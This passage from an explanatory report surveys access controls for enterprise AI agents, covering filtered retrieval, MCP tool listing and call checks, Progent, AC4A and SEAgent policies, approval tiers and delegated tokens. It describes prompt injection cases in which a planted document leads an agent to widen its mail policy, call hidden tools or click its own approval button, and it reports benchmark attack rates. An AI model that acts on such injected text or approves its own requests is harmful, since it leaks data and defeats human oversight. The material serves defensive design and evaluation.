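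Arceo and Narsing report a similar but less convincing gain. In their test with artificial vectors, gating raised precision@5, the share of returned passages that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. A separate index for each tenant, which is just as secure, scored 0.200 and also found every relevant passage. The gated search probably scored higher only because it returned shorter lists.

### Separate indexes

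Some organisations build one index per tenant or role, because a search can't return a passage that its index doesn't contain. Each search is then fast and needs no filter, but a document that ten roles may read has to be stored in ten indexes. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) found that one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index.

One method divides passages into partitions that can overlap where roles share documents, and copies only some passages. It ran queries up to six times faster than filtering on a shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues group passages by the exact combination of roles that may read them, then copy or merge groups within a storage budget. They find that a shared index with a filter is more efficient when a user may read most of the collection.

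*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the approaches in an insurance example, where a claims officer may see only the claims in her own queue. The system filters by tags during the search, filters again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate space. Dana's company could similarly keep salaries in a separate index and client files in one shared, filtered index. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes a more experimental option, in which the software transforms the vectors differently under each policy, so a query matches only documents under its own policy.

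### The four assumptions

Arceo and Narsing guarantee zero leakage for any set of queries under four assumptions, A1 to A4. Each can fail in practice.

Assumption **A1** is that the authentication provider maps every login token to the right tenant. If it identifies Dana as someone in HR, the gate works as designed but gives her that person's permissions. Liu's memory system has the same weakness. It shows only public items when it can't identify a participant, but it has no defence when it confidently identifies the wrong person.

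**A2** is that each document gets its ownership tags at ingestion and that the tags never change. The guarantee also depends on the tags being correct. An HR spreadsheet saved in the sales folder may get sales tags, and the filter will then let everyone in sales retrieve it. Liu and colleagues report that some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were wrong. Using a model to determine permissions doesn't obviously help. In one study they cite, an AI-driven role filter reached an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter reached 0.93 to 0.94.

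**A3** treats the model as untrusted, so it controls only what enters the context. It can't remove knowledge already in the model's weights. If the company had fine-tuned the shared model on HR records, the model could reveal salaries regardless of what the search returned. A separate model for each tenant would prevent this, but Arceo and Narsing consider that too costly at scale.

**A4** is that the database applies the filters it accepts. As a safeguard, OGX filters the results again after every search, even when the database has already filtered them.

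Arceo and Narsing also exclude a compromised server, insiders with access to the infrastructure, and side channels such as response times. Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can turn vectors back into text and use relevance scores to learn whether a particular document exists, so the vectors and scores need protection along with the passages. Liu adds that forbidden text can still influence the ranking of permitted items through shared statistics, such as how common a word is, unless each audience has its own statistics. Retrieval filters also don't control what the agent does with a passage that Dana is allowed to read.

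### Stale permissions and cached results

Permission tags stored with passages can become outdated. When Dana moves to finance, the server can apply her new attributes as soon as her login reflects the move. But when a document's permissions change, somebody has to update the tags on every passage cut from it, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies as a main weakness of storing permissions with the passages. The company can reduce this work by tagging passages with something stable, such as the client's number, and recording elsewhere who handles that client. Reassigning the client then requires changing only one record.

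An application can also ask a separate permission service at query time. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes how to do this with OpenFGA, an open-source permission service. The application can fetch the list of documents the user may read before it searches, or search first and have the service check each candidate. Checking each candidate keeps the decisions as current as the service's records, but it still filters after the search, with the same loss of recall.

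If one system stores the passages and another stores the permissions, the two can also be out of sync for a while after each change. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 ms, and no gap when a single database updated both together. They simulated the two systems inside one PostgreSQL database, so real gaps could be much longer. A company that copies permissions from its file server every night would have gaps of up to a day.

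An agent that works for hours also raises the question of when to check permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that organisations should choose deliberately between applying permissions as they stood when the task began, when the agent read the data or when it finished, and that the system should check permissions at every retrieval. If the system checked only at the start, an agent could keep reading a client's files all afternoon after Dana had lost access to them.

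Deleting a document may not remove it completely. Liu and colleagues describe research which found that vectors marked as deleted remained in HNSW indexes until a rebuild, and that attackers could still reconstruct text from them. Rebuilding takes time, and Han and colleagues point out that removing many vectors from a shared index can break the links between the remaining ones and make a rebuild necessary.

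Caches, which store earlier results, can bypass the filter. Suppose the search tool stores results under the text of the query. Someone in HR searches for staff available in May and gets passages from salary files. When Dana's agent sends the same query an hour later, the cache returns HR's results without checking her permissions. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in agent systems, suggests not sharing caches between users or separating them by tenant tag. A tenant tag would not help in this case, because HR and sales belong to the same company. A shared cache would have to store the results with the permissions that produced them, and discard them when those permissions change.

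A conversation history works much like a cache. Passages from an earlier turn stay in the context, and the model can use them after the user has lost access to the source. Arceo and Narsing address this by checking authorisation again at every turn. Liu rechecks every stored item before each call to the model, so a withdrawn permission takes effect from the next call but does not affect one already running.

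## Restricting which tools an agent can see and call

A filter on the company's file search keeps salaries away from Dana's agent, but the agent's finance connector accepts any query and its mail tool sends to any address. The company can control which tools the agent can see and check each call before it runs.

### How tools reach an agent

A model learns about a tool from a description in its context, which gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. According to *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), developers used to write separate code to connect each provider's tools and had to change it whenever the model or the tool changed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives them a common format. The owner of a system such as a finance database runs an MCP server that offers tools. The host, the application that runs the agent, connects to the server and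 passes messages between it and the model.

The host sends `tools/list` to the server, which returns a description of each tool, and the host puts these descriptions in the model's context. When the model picks a tool, the host sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the function and returns the result. A host can connect to many servers at once, so the model's context may contain descriptions of hundreds of tools.

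MCP requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but largely leaves the method to them. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) criticises tool protocols for not specifying which tools each credential makes visible. The July 2026 version of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) explicitly allows a server to vary its tool list with the caller's authorisation, a provision missing from the matching passage in the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A server that lists every tool to every caller still complies, as long as it controls access when someone calls a tool.

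### One call, two checks

Suppose the company replaces its finance connector with an MCP server that has three tools. `get_payment_terms` takes a client number, `run_query` takes any database query, and `issue_refund` pays money back. When the host requests the tool list, it passes on Dana's login token. The server determines that she works in sales and returns only `get_payment_terms`. The model has no description of `run_query`, so it is unlikely to call it by mistake.

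The agent then calls `get_payment_terms` for client 17. Before running the function, the server checks that Dana may use this tool, that the argument is a single client number, and that Dana handles client 17. If the agent mixes up the digits and asks for client 71, which Dana does not handle, only the last check fails. The check at listing time could not have caught this error, because the agent chose the right tool.

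The server has to check the tool's name again at each call because a model can call a tool that never appeared in its list. An injected document may mention the tool, or the model may guess its name. Hosts can also cache the list, for five minutes in the specification's example, so a tool may stay on it after Dana loses access. The company gateway in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) recomputes the caller's permitted tools at every call and refuses any others. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) puts a similar check in the host, which keeps an allowlist for each server and refuses a forbidden call before any data reaches the network, even if the server advertised the tool.

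Some tools return an identifier, such as a draft number, for use in later calls. According to MCP's guidance, the identifier does not itself grant access, so a server that can identify its callers should check their authorisation each time they use one. Otherwise, anyone who learned the number of another user's draft could open it.

The check at call time would be enough for security alone, since it stops a forbidden call whether or not the model saw the tool. Hiding tools mainly keeps the model from attempting calls that will fail. It also hides the tool descriptions, which can reveal what systems a company runs, from people who don't need them.

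### Prompt instructions compared with a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared hiding forbidden tools from an agent with telling the agent not to use them. A proxy program between the agents and MCP servers hid the tools. Each tool has a tag such as "payments", each agent has a signed token naming its role, and a policy file maps roles to tags. The proxy lists only the tools whose tags are allowed for the agent's role, and it checks the tags again at each call.

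The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. They covered five pairs of domains: analytics to payments, analytics to identity management, developer tools to payments, messaging to identity management, and customer records to payments. Fifty tasks asked for the forbidden action directly, 50 only implied it, 50 falsely claimed authority, and 50 began with a harmless step that led to a forbidden one. The model saw 71 to 182 tools, depending on the pair.

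The unauthorised invocation rate in the table is the share of tasks in which the model picked a tool from the forbidden domain. The allowlist was a system prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade all others.

| Model and condition | Direct | Implied | False authority | Two-step | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no rule | 52% | 52% | 56% | 34% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, allowlist in prompt | 34% | 58% | 34% | 22% | 37.0% |
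| Llama 3.1 8B, no rule | 62% | 82% | 84% | 36% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, allowlist in prompt | 6% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no rule | 58% | 82% | 96% | 38% | 68.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, allowlist in prompt | 12% | 12% | 22% | 0% | 11.5% |
| All three, behind the proxy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models in the "no rule" rows had no instructions about permissions and picked the tool that best fitted the request, so those rows don't show disobedience. Uppala's abstract describes the 48–68% as happening "even when explicitly instructed not to", which contradicts the set-up of the experiment. The evidence against prompting comes from the allowlist rows, where the improvement ranges from large for Llama to small for Qwen.

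The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The rate counts the model's choices rather than completed actions, so a server that checked only at call time would have blocked every one of these calls and still scored 4–37% with the allowlist. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool on every task, so they could not refuse. All three models are small, and none dates from 2026.

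A second experiment let the models decide whether to call a tool. It used 140 permitted requests and 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy.

| Model | Permitted requests completed (no rule / allowlist / proxy) | Impossible requests with no tool call (allowlist / proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% / 77.9% / 82.1% | 13% / 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% / 60.7% / 48.6% | 35% / 86% |
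| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% / 19.3% / 18.6% | 99% / 99% |

The proxy never refused a permitted call, so its false-block rate was zero, but Qwen completed 68 permitted requests behind it, compared with 85 under the allowlist. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in which tools the model sees and warns against blaming them on the proxy. Someone relying on Qwen would still get less work done behind the proxy. Haiku's low scores may reflect caution, because it almost never called a tool when none was suitable. That suggests it might also have declined many of the 200 adversarial tasks if it had been free to, although those requests were different.

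With the proxy in place, Llama still called a tool on 71 of the 100 impossible requests. A proxy can hide the tool a request needs, but it can't stop the model from calling an unsuitable one instead.

The proxy's median processing time was about 1.5 ms on a single machine, whereas an allowlist for 500 tools would add roughly 25,000 tokens to every request. The proxy does not protect against a stolen signing key, malicious tool descriptions, or an agent that delegates to another agent with broader permissions. The token also contains the agent's role rather than its user's, so a sales agent would offer Dana and a trainee the same tools unless the company also restricted tools by user.

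### Rules about a call's arguments

Tags on whole tools are too coarse for email. Dana's agent needs the mail tool, but only for one recipient. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) compares its system with a defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. That defence could only remove a tool completely or leave it open to any use, and it let more attacks through and completed less legitimate work than Progent.

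Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions, so a rule for Dana could allow `send_email` only when the recipient is the client's address. A call to tool $t$ with arguments $v$ goes through when

$$\big(\forall R \in F_t : \neg e_R(v)\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\exists R \in L_t : e_R(v)\big)$$

where $F_t$ and $L_t$ are the forbidding and allowing rules for the tool and $e_R$ is the condition in rule $R$. In other words, no forbidding rule applies and at least one allowing rule does. Progent blocks everything else and sends the agent an explanation, so that it can try another way.

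Nobody could write such rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes revised policies. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, then tests whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy allows and $P'$ is the proposal. If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. Any proposal that would allow a new call needs approval. If a client's document asks for a copy of the proposal to go to a second address and the model adds that address to the policy, the solver flags the addition, even though the document fooled the model.

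Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt injection benchmarks, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

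In these runs, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's warnings had no effect on the main results. The initial policy without updates reduced AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from fixing the permitted calls before the agent read anything untrusted. The rate was zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to review.

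*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies and covers tool calls but not the agent's written answers, and that malicious tool results might loosen a policy during an update. The solver prevents such loosening only if whoever approves expansions reads them. A more important limitation for data leakage is that a standing rule allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools on AgentDojo, so the test reveals little about agents that read more than they need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats even low-risk reads as actions that need authorisation. Progent also assumes an honest user. If Dana asked for salaries under a pretext, the model would write a policy to suit the pretext, and only a fixed company rule that overrides that policy could stop her.

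### Permissions on the data itself

A Progent rule applies to one tool, so a company with two mail tools needs a rule for each. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. An application describes its data as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission consists of a place in the tree and an action. Permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month, but it doesn't cover July or allow the agent to create an event in June.

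For every call, the application supplies a function that turns the tool's name and arguments into the permissions the call needs. Another function, $\text{diff}$, works out how much of a need remains after taking one granted permission into account. AC4A goes through the granted permissions $h_1, \dots, h_k$ for the relevant action:

$$R_0 = \{\text{need}\}, \qquad R_i = \bigcup_{n \in R_{i-1}} \text{diff}(n, h_i)$$

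The call runs only if $R_k$ is empty. If the agent requests January and February but has permission only for January, February remains in $R_k$, so AC4A blocks the call and shows the user the missing permission.

The same permissions apply when the agent uses a web browser, since an agent without access to the calendar tool might otherwise open the calendar's web page. A configuration file links parts of the page to places in the tree, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts before the agent sees the page. Parts that the file doesn't mention stay visible. If the page's design changes, the file can become out of date, and the agent may then see protected data.

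Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game with a protected history and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not see July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book a particular one and to read the credit card. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real sites, but Sharma and Grossman did not measure an attack success rate or a false-block rate, so AC4A's effect has not been quantified as Progent's has.

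The AC4A paper describes the work of writing and maintaining the mappings as the system's most significant practical limitation. AC4A also can't conveniently express a rule such as "pay only amounts under 200 dollars", which Progent can handle as a condition on an argument. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event could later use that permission to delete another on the same day.

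### Rules about sequences of calls

Neither Progent nor AC4A records where the contents of a call came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) proposes SEAgent, which records each run as a directed graph of the information and requests passed between the user, agents, tools and document collections. It applies mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent regardless of its instructions. SEAgent's version is less strict than the name suggests, because when a rule requires the user's decision, the user can choose "always allow" and create a permanent exception.

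Each tool has labels for what it acts on, how it acts (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether it returns personal data. A rule combines a path through the graph with conditions on the labels. For example, one rule forbids any path to the mail tool from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. If Dana's agent read a salary record and passed its notes to the checking agent, the rule would stop the checking agent from emailing anyone, because the path runs through both agents.

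SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. It also reached zero on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, including a version in which the malicious text came from a document search. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind and used a language model to label the tools, with people correcting its output. A company with poorer labels should expect worse results, particularly because SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

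Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on legitimate work with a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent blocked no legitimate task that needed one or two tools and about 5% (two cases) of those that needed three or more. Both were blocked because a label marked Wikipedia as untrustworthy. The share of correct tool calls rose in some groups of tasks and fell in others. The largest drop, from 74% to 50% on two-tool tasks, occurred with SEAgent's memory component switched on. Evidence on several agents working together is thin. Ji and colleagues traced one case, in which an untrusted browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door and SEAgent blocked the request. Their test of multi-agent performance left out the labels and rules, so it is unknown how often the rules would block useful cooperation.

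The graph shows that the agent read something before it wrote an email, but not whether the email contains what the agent read. If Dana's company labelled the discount floor as sensitive, the rule would block the proposal even when the agent had left the floor out. SEAgent limits such errors by clearing the graph after each user request and restoring only the links to earlier material that the agent reuses. To tell a proposal that includes the floor from one that doesn't, the system would need labels on the data inside the tool call's arguments.

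### When a credential drops the policy's limits

In the mail example from Zhou and Zhang, the policy lets an agent send summary $S$ to Alice, but the credential says only "may send mail". They state the condition that this system breaks. Every effect the implementation allows must also be an effect the approved policy allows:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

$P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects that those controls allow. The mapping $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. In the example, the right-hand side contains only sending $S$ to Alice, while the left-hand side contains sending any message to any address. An implementation that allows less than the policy still meets the condition, although it may block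 useful work.

The mail credential is a realistic case because standard credentials are coarse. They usually carry scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. Google publishes the scopes that authorise each method in 517 of its APIs. Any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough to call it, and Google leaves the choice to the developer (*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, 2026). A developer who picks a broad scope gives the agent more authority than the call needs.

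The company can restore the missing limits by having the mail service check the recipient and content, or by checking them before the request reaches the service. A proxy such as Uppala's or Progent's is positioned to make these earlier checks, but this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. Shi and colleagues note that the proxy version of Progent can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to them bypass the MCP servers. Blocking such routes requires controls below the agent's own process.

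The mapping $\alpha$ can also be wrong. In AC4A, the application's permission function performs this mapping, and Sharma and Grossman describe a function that lists only January as needed when the call reads data through mid-February. Even though the policy is correct and AC4A applies it correctly, the agent reads two weeks of data that nobody approved. To reduce such errors, Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list the data each tool may access or send, who receives it and what the tool may change. They have not tested the idea, and somebody would have to update each contract whenever a tool's behaviour changed.

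A rule can easily limit the recipient by comparing the address argument with an approved value. Limiting the content is harder. If the user approves an existing summary, the service can compare the message with the approved text. But Dana gives permission to send a proposal that the agent has not written yet, so checking its content requires tracking where each part of the text came from.

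## Giving the agent less authority than its user

A retrieval filter or tool proxy that checks Dana's permissions lets her agent do anything she can do. Her role allows her to email clients, edit their records and read the discount floor. The company trusts her with this access because she knows her clients and answers for her mistakes, but it may want tighter limits on software that acts on text written by strangers.

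### Whose login the agent uses

Many agents work in their user's session or hold the user's access token, so every service treats the agent's requests as the user's. The agent can't open a salary file that the user can't open. But the user's role covers their whole job, so an agent writing a proposal for one client can also read the files of all the user's other clients. Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that organisations should treat agents as "lower-trust identities", because an agent may complete a task in ways that nobody foresaw when granting its permissions.

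Other agents use a shared service account, which needs every permission that any of its users might need. This creates the confused deputy problem. It also makes leaks hard to investigate because, as Scott notes, a log that names only the service account doesn't show who authorised the access or why. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can have a similar problem. According to Microsoft, people who build agents can put their own credentials into the agents' tools, and everyone who uses those agents then has the builder's access. If an HR manager builds a staffing agent this way, Dana can search HR files through it. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a July roadmap item, announces a setting that lets administrators prevent this.

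An agent can instead have its own identity and act for a named user. One way to do this is OAuth token exchange, a standard for swapping one access token for another. The agent's platform presents Dana's token to an authorisation server and receives a new token for a particular service. The new token can record that the agent is acting for Dana. A design on the AWS Security Blog uses such an exchange with Salesforce, which then returns only the records the user may see.

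The exchange by itself can still give the agent all of Dana's rights in that service. To give it fewer, the company has to set limits for the agent as well, and allow only what both sets of permissions contain:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{Dana}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whom the log names |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited login | everything Dana can | Dana |
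| Shared service account | everything any user might need | the service account |
| Own identity, acting for Dana | what both Dana and the agent may access | Dana and the agent |

Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reports that, as of July 2026, new Copilot Studio agents automatically get their own identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Administrators can then review each agent's permissions and sign-ins. However, Microsoft points out that identity and OAuth permissions can't determine whether a particular agent should take a specific action for a specific user at a given moment.

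### A strict subset and three tiers

Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, proposes a system that addresses both problems. It delivers company knowledge to agents and takes its name from Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run their applications. If user $u$ has permissions $P_u$, the permissions of her agent $a_u$ must satisfy

$$P_{a_u} \subset P_u$$

The inclusion is strict, so there is always at least one thing Dana can do that her agent can't. For any operation $o$ that both can do, the agent needs at least as much approval as Dana, $T(o, a_u) \geq T(o, u)$, where $T$ is the approval tier. The system checks both conditions when somebody registers an agent's permissions, and rejects a profile that equals or exceeds the user's.

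The subset rule guarantees little on its own, because an agent that lacks just one trivial permission satisfies it. Most of the protection comes from how the company assigns operations to tiers.

| Tier | What has to happen first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | nothing | reading files, drafting documents |
| Soft approval | the user confirms in the agent's interface | sending an internal message |
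| Strong approval | the user confirms through a separate channel with a second authentication factor, such as a fingerprint | emailing outsiders, signing a contract |
| Excluded | the agent can't even request the action | committing to a price, dismissing an employee |

Strong approval needs a separate channel because an agent might otherwise approve its own requests. If the agent controls Dana's browser and the approval button is on a web page, an instruction hidden in a client's document could make the agent click the button. Mouzouni therefore requires a channel outside the agent's execution environment that the agent can neither read nor write to, and requires the user to authenticate separately.

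The prototype uses one-time codes. In eight tests, the code never appeared in any response the agent could see, the server rejected 100 wrong guesses, and the agent could not use the soft-approval route for an action that needed strong approval. These tests simulated the separate channel, so they checked the server's logic but not a real phone or authenticator app. Mouzouni also wrote a formal specification of the permission rule but had not yet run the checking software on it.

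### Five attempted actions

Mouzouni compared the tiered model, RBAC, and no governance on five attempted actions, using invented data for a ten-person consulting firm.

| Attempted action | No governance | RBAC | Tiered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confidential pricing | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Read HR salary data from a sales session | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Sign a contract autonomously | allowed | blocked | blocked |
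| Read finance records from a sales role | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Change client records autonomously | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Total blocked | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

RBAC let the pricing email through because the sales role may send email. The tiered model stopped it because every email the agent sends in this test needs strong approval. Mouzouni writes that the tiered model, unlike RBAC, can tell an email with pricing from one without, but the mechanism doesn't look at the text and would also stop a message that confirmed a meeting. The test included no harmless emails, so it can't show how much ordinary work would have to wait.

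"Blocked" here means that the email doesn't go out without approval. If Dana approves it, the pricing leaves the company. Withholding email permission from the agent would have stopped the message too, so an RBAC system with a separate, narrower role for agents could also have scored five out of five. With the tiers, the agent can still prepare the email and ask for approval.

The RBAC score also depends on the chosen roles. Mouzouni's sample policy lets a sales representative edit her own clients' files, and an agent that inherited this role could do the same without asking. There were only five cases, all written by the system's designer, so the difference between four and five shows how the mechanism works but not how often it would matter. The tiers don't govern what the agent retrieves. In the same paper's separate 200-query comparison, a plain role filter leaked less than the full system.

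### Approval channels on commercial platforms

Mouzouni also read the published documentation of four enterprise platforms in early 2026 and compared their approval channels with the three isolation conditions. All four could involve a person, but none met all three conditions. Copilot Studio came closest by sending requests through Outlook email, but the answer returned to the agent's workflow as data that later steps could read. Salesforce's Agentforce passed questions to a person within the same conversation. Amazon's Bedrock Agents returned the confirmation in the session the agent was using, and Google's Vertex AI placed confirmed calls in the model's next input. None required separate authentication for the approval.

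The survey describes how these channels work, but Mouzouni didn't try to forge an approval on any of them. An agent gains little if it can only read "approved" in its next input. The danger is greater if it can write to the channel or read a reusable code.

Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap item from September, describes a setting for each tool that pauses the call until a person approves it, whatever the agent's instructions say, so the decision to pause is made outside the model. However, the approval request appears in the channel where people talk to the agent, such as Teams, and the item mentions no second factor. Microsoft still listed the feature as in development.

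Bedrock Agents, the Amazon product in the survey, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a page on a personal site. On AWS's newer AgentCore platform, developers can place human approval steps around an agent in a larger workflow. AWS recommends tiers much like Mouzouni's, in which read-only operations run freely and external communications need stricter approval, possibly through a separate channel. A separate feature, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now offers a managed consent portal* (2026), handles consent when a user connects an agent to a service such as Slack. This consent covers the connection and doesn't replace approval of individual emails.

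Companies can build an isolated channel with a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). NHIMG's *CIBA adds human approval to agent actions beyond the browser* explains that the agent sends a request to an authorisation server, the server contacts the user on another device, and the agent receives a token only if the user agrees. Descope, which sells a competing identity service, says that Amazon's Cognito, the default authorisation server for resources that agents use, doesn't support CIBA. The survey's entries for Salesforce and Google date from early 2026 and may be out of date.

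Even over an isolated channel, the approval request has to describe the action accurately. If the agent writes the message shown on Dana's phone, it could request approval for one email and send another. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore ties each approval to the exact action, its parameters and the session, and lets the agent use it only once.

### Passing authority to further agents

Dana's agent sends its draft to a checking agent, which needs to read the draft and the pricing rules but doesn't need to send email. The simplest setup is to give the checking agent the first agent's credential unchanged. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these common frameworks for building agents limits delegated authority by default. They acknowledge that the frameworks aren't presented as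 authorisation systems. MCP's authorisation rules do better, since they tie a token to one server and support expiry, but they don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem.

Token exchange can record a chain of agents acting for one another. As Muruaga points out, recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority at each step. In his design, a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$ lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. Software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

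$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

$A$ and $D$ follow the same rule as $R$, so permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. Suppose Dana's agent may read files and send email for client 17, and the checking role may read files and add comments for any client. The checking agent can then only read client 17's files.

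Some tokens let an agent do this narrowing without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, which *CAPMAS* (2026) uses for agents, carry a list of restrictions and a signature that changes with each addition. The issuer starts with a secret key $K$ and computes

$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

where $id$ identifies the token, $c_i$ is the $i$-th restriction and HMAC is a function that nobody can run backwards to recover the key. An agent adds a restriction, computes the new signature and passes on only that one. The next agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove an earlier one because it never sees the earlier signature.

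Deciding which restrictions to add is harder, because a user asks for a proposal in ordinary language and no fixed list of permissions covers everything such a request might need. *CAPMAS* therefore searches for permissions that suit the request instead of having a large model read the whole list. If the wrong permissions were chosen, the token would be secure but would give access to the wrong files. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes other kinds of limits, such as delegation that holds only under stated conditions (an agent may read a mailbox only from inside the company network) and delegation that may pass through only a fixed number of agents.

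Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues a new token for each delegation and checks every tool call. Each token covers one subtask, expires soon and works only for the agent that received it. They simulated 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 when the credential was passed on unchanged, and 1.5 on average with the broker. The average depends on the size of the simulated subtasks, and the simulation didn't include a language model. The test supports the claim that the broker enforces narrow permissions, but someone still has to write them. The restriction to one agent also fails if an attacker can impersonate that agent.

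### Expiry and revocation

If Dana cancels the proposal, the company wants to withdraw the checking agent's authority too. A central service that issues every token can revoke one along with all the tokens derived from it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that contacting this service at each step adds delay. Tokens that agents narrow by themselves avoid the delay, but revoking them without a central check remains an open problem. A short lifetime reduces the damage because even a token that nobody can revoke soon expires.

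If the checking agent also works for one of Dana's colleagues, cancelling her proposal shouldn't stop the agent from working for him. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that tracks delegations as a graph and keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains. They also point out that withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted. Cancelling it requires the service's cooperation.

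### Limits that several agents share

Narrowing each agent's permissions doesn't necessarily limit what a group of agents can do. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents that may each buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Similarly, if a task may read 20 client records and five sub-agents each receive that allowance, together they can read 100.

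*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) measured this effect in a system that counts each agent's past actions separately. Each agent got exactly two approved actions before the system stepped in, so $N$ agents got $2N$. Fernandez presents this linear growth as a success because coordination gave the agents nothing extra, but the system would fail a company that meant to allow only two actions in total.

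The remedy is a shared counter. Before an agent acts, the system checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the last item. Retries should carry the same identifier as the original request so the service can detect duplicates. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for instance by splitting the request or using another tool, and the new request would then look unrelated to the first. Until the system confirms whether the first purchase went through, it has to treat the item as possibly bought.

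Muruaga's design gives each session a budget that limits, among other things, irreversible actions and delegation steps. Each sub-agent inherits the amount already used. He proves that the resources an agent can reach never grow along a delegation chain. The proof only compares each agent with its parent, so it doesn't by itself limit what two concurrent agents can reach together. The system must also check their requests one at a time for forbidden combinations, or one agent could read a confidential file while another gets permission to send email.

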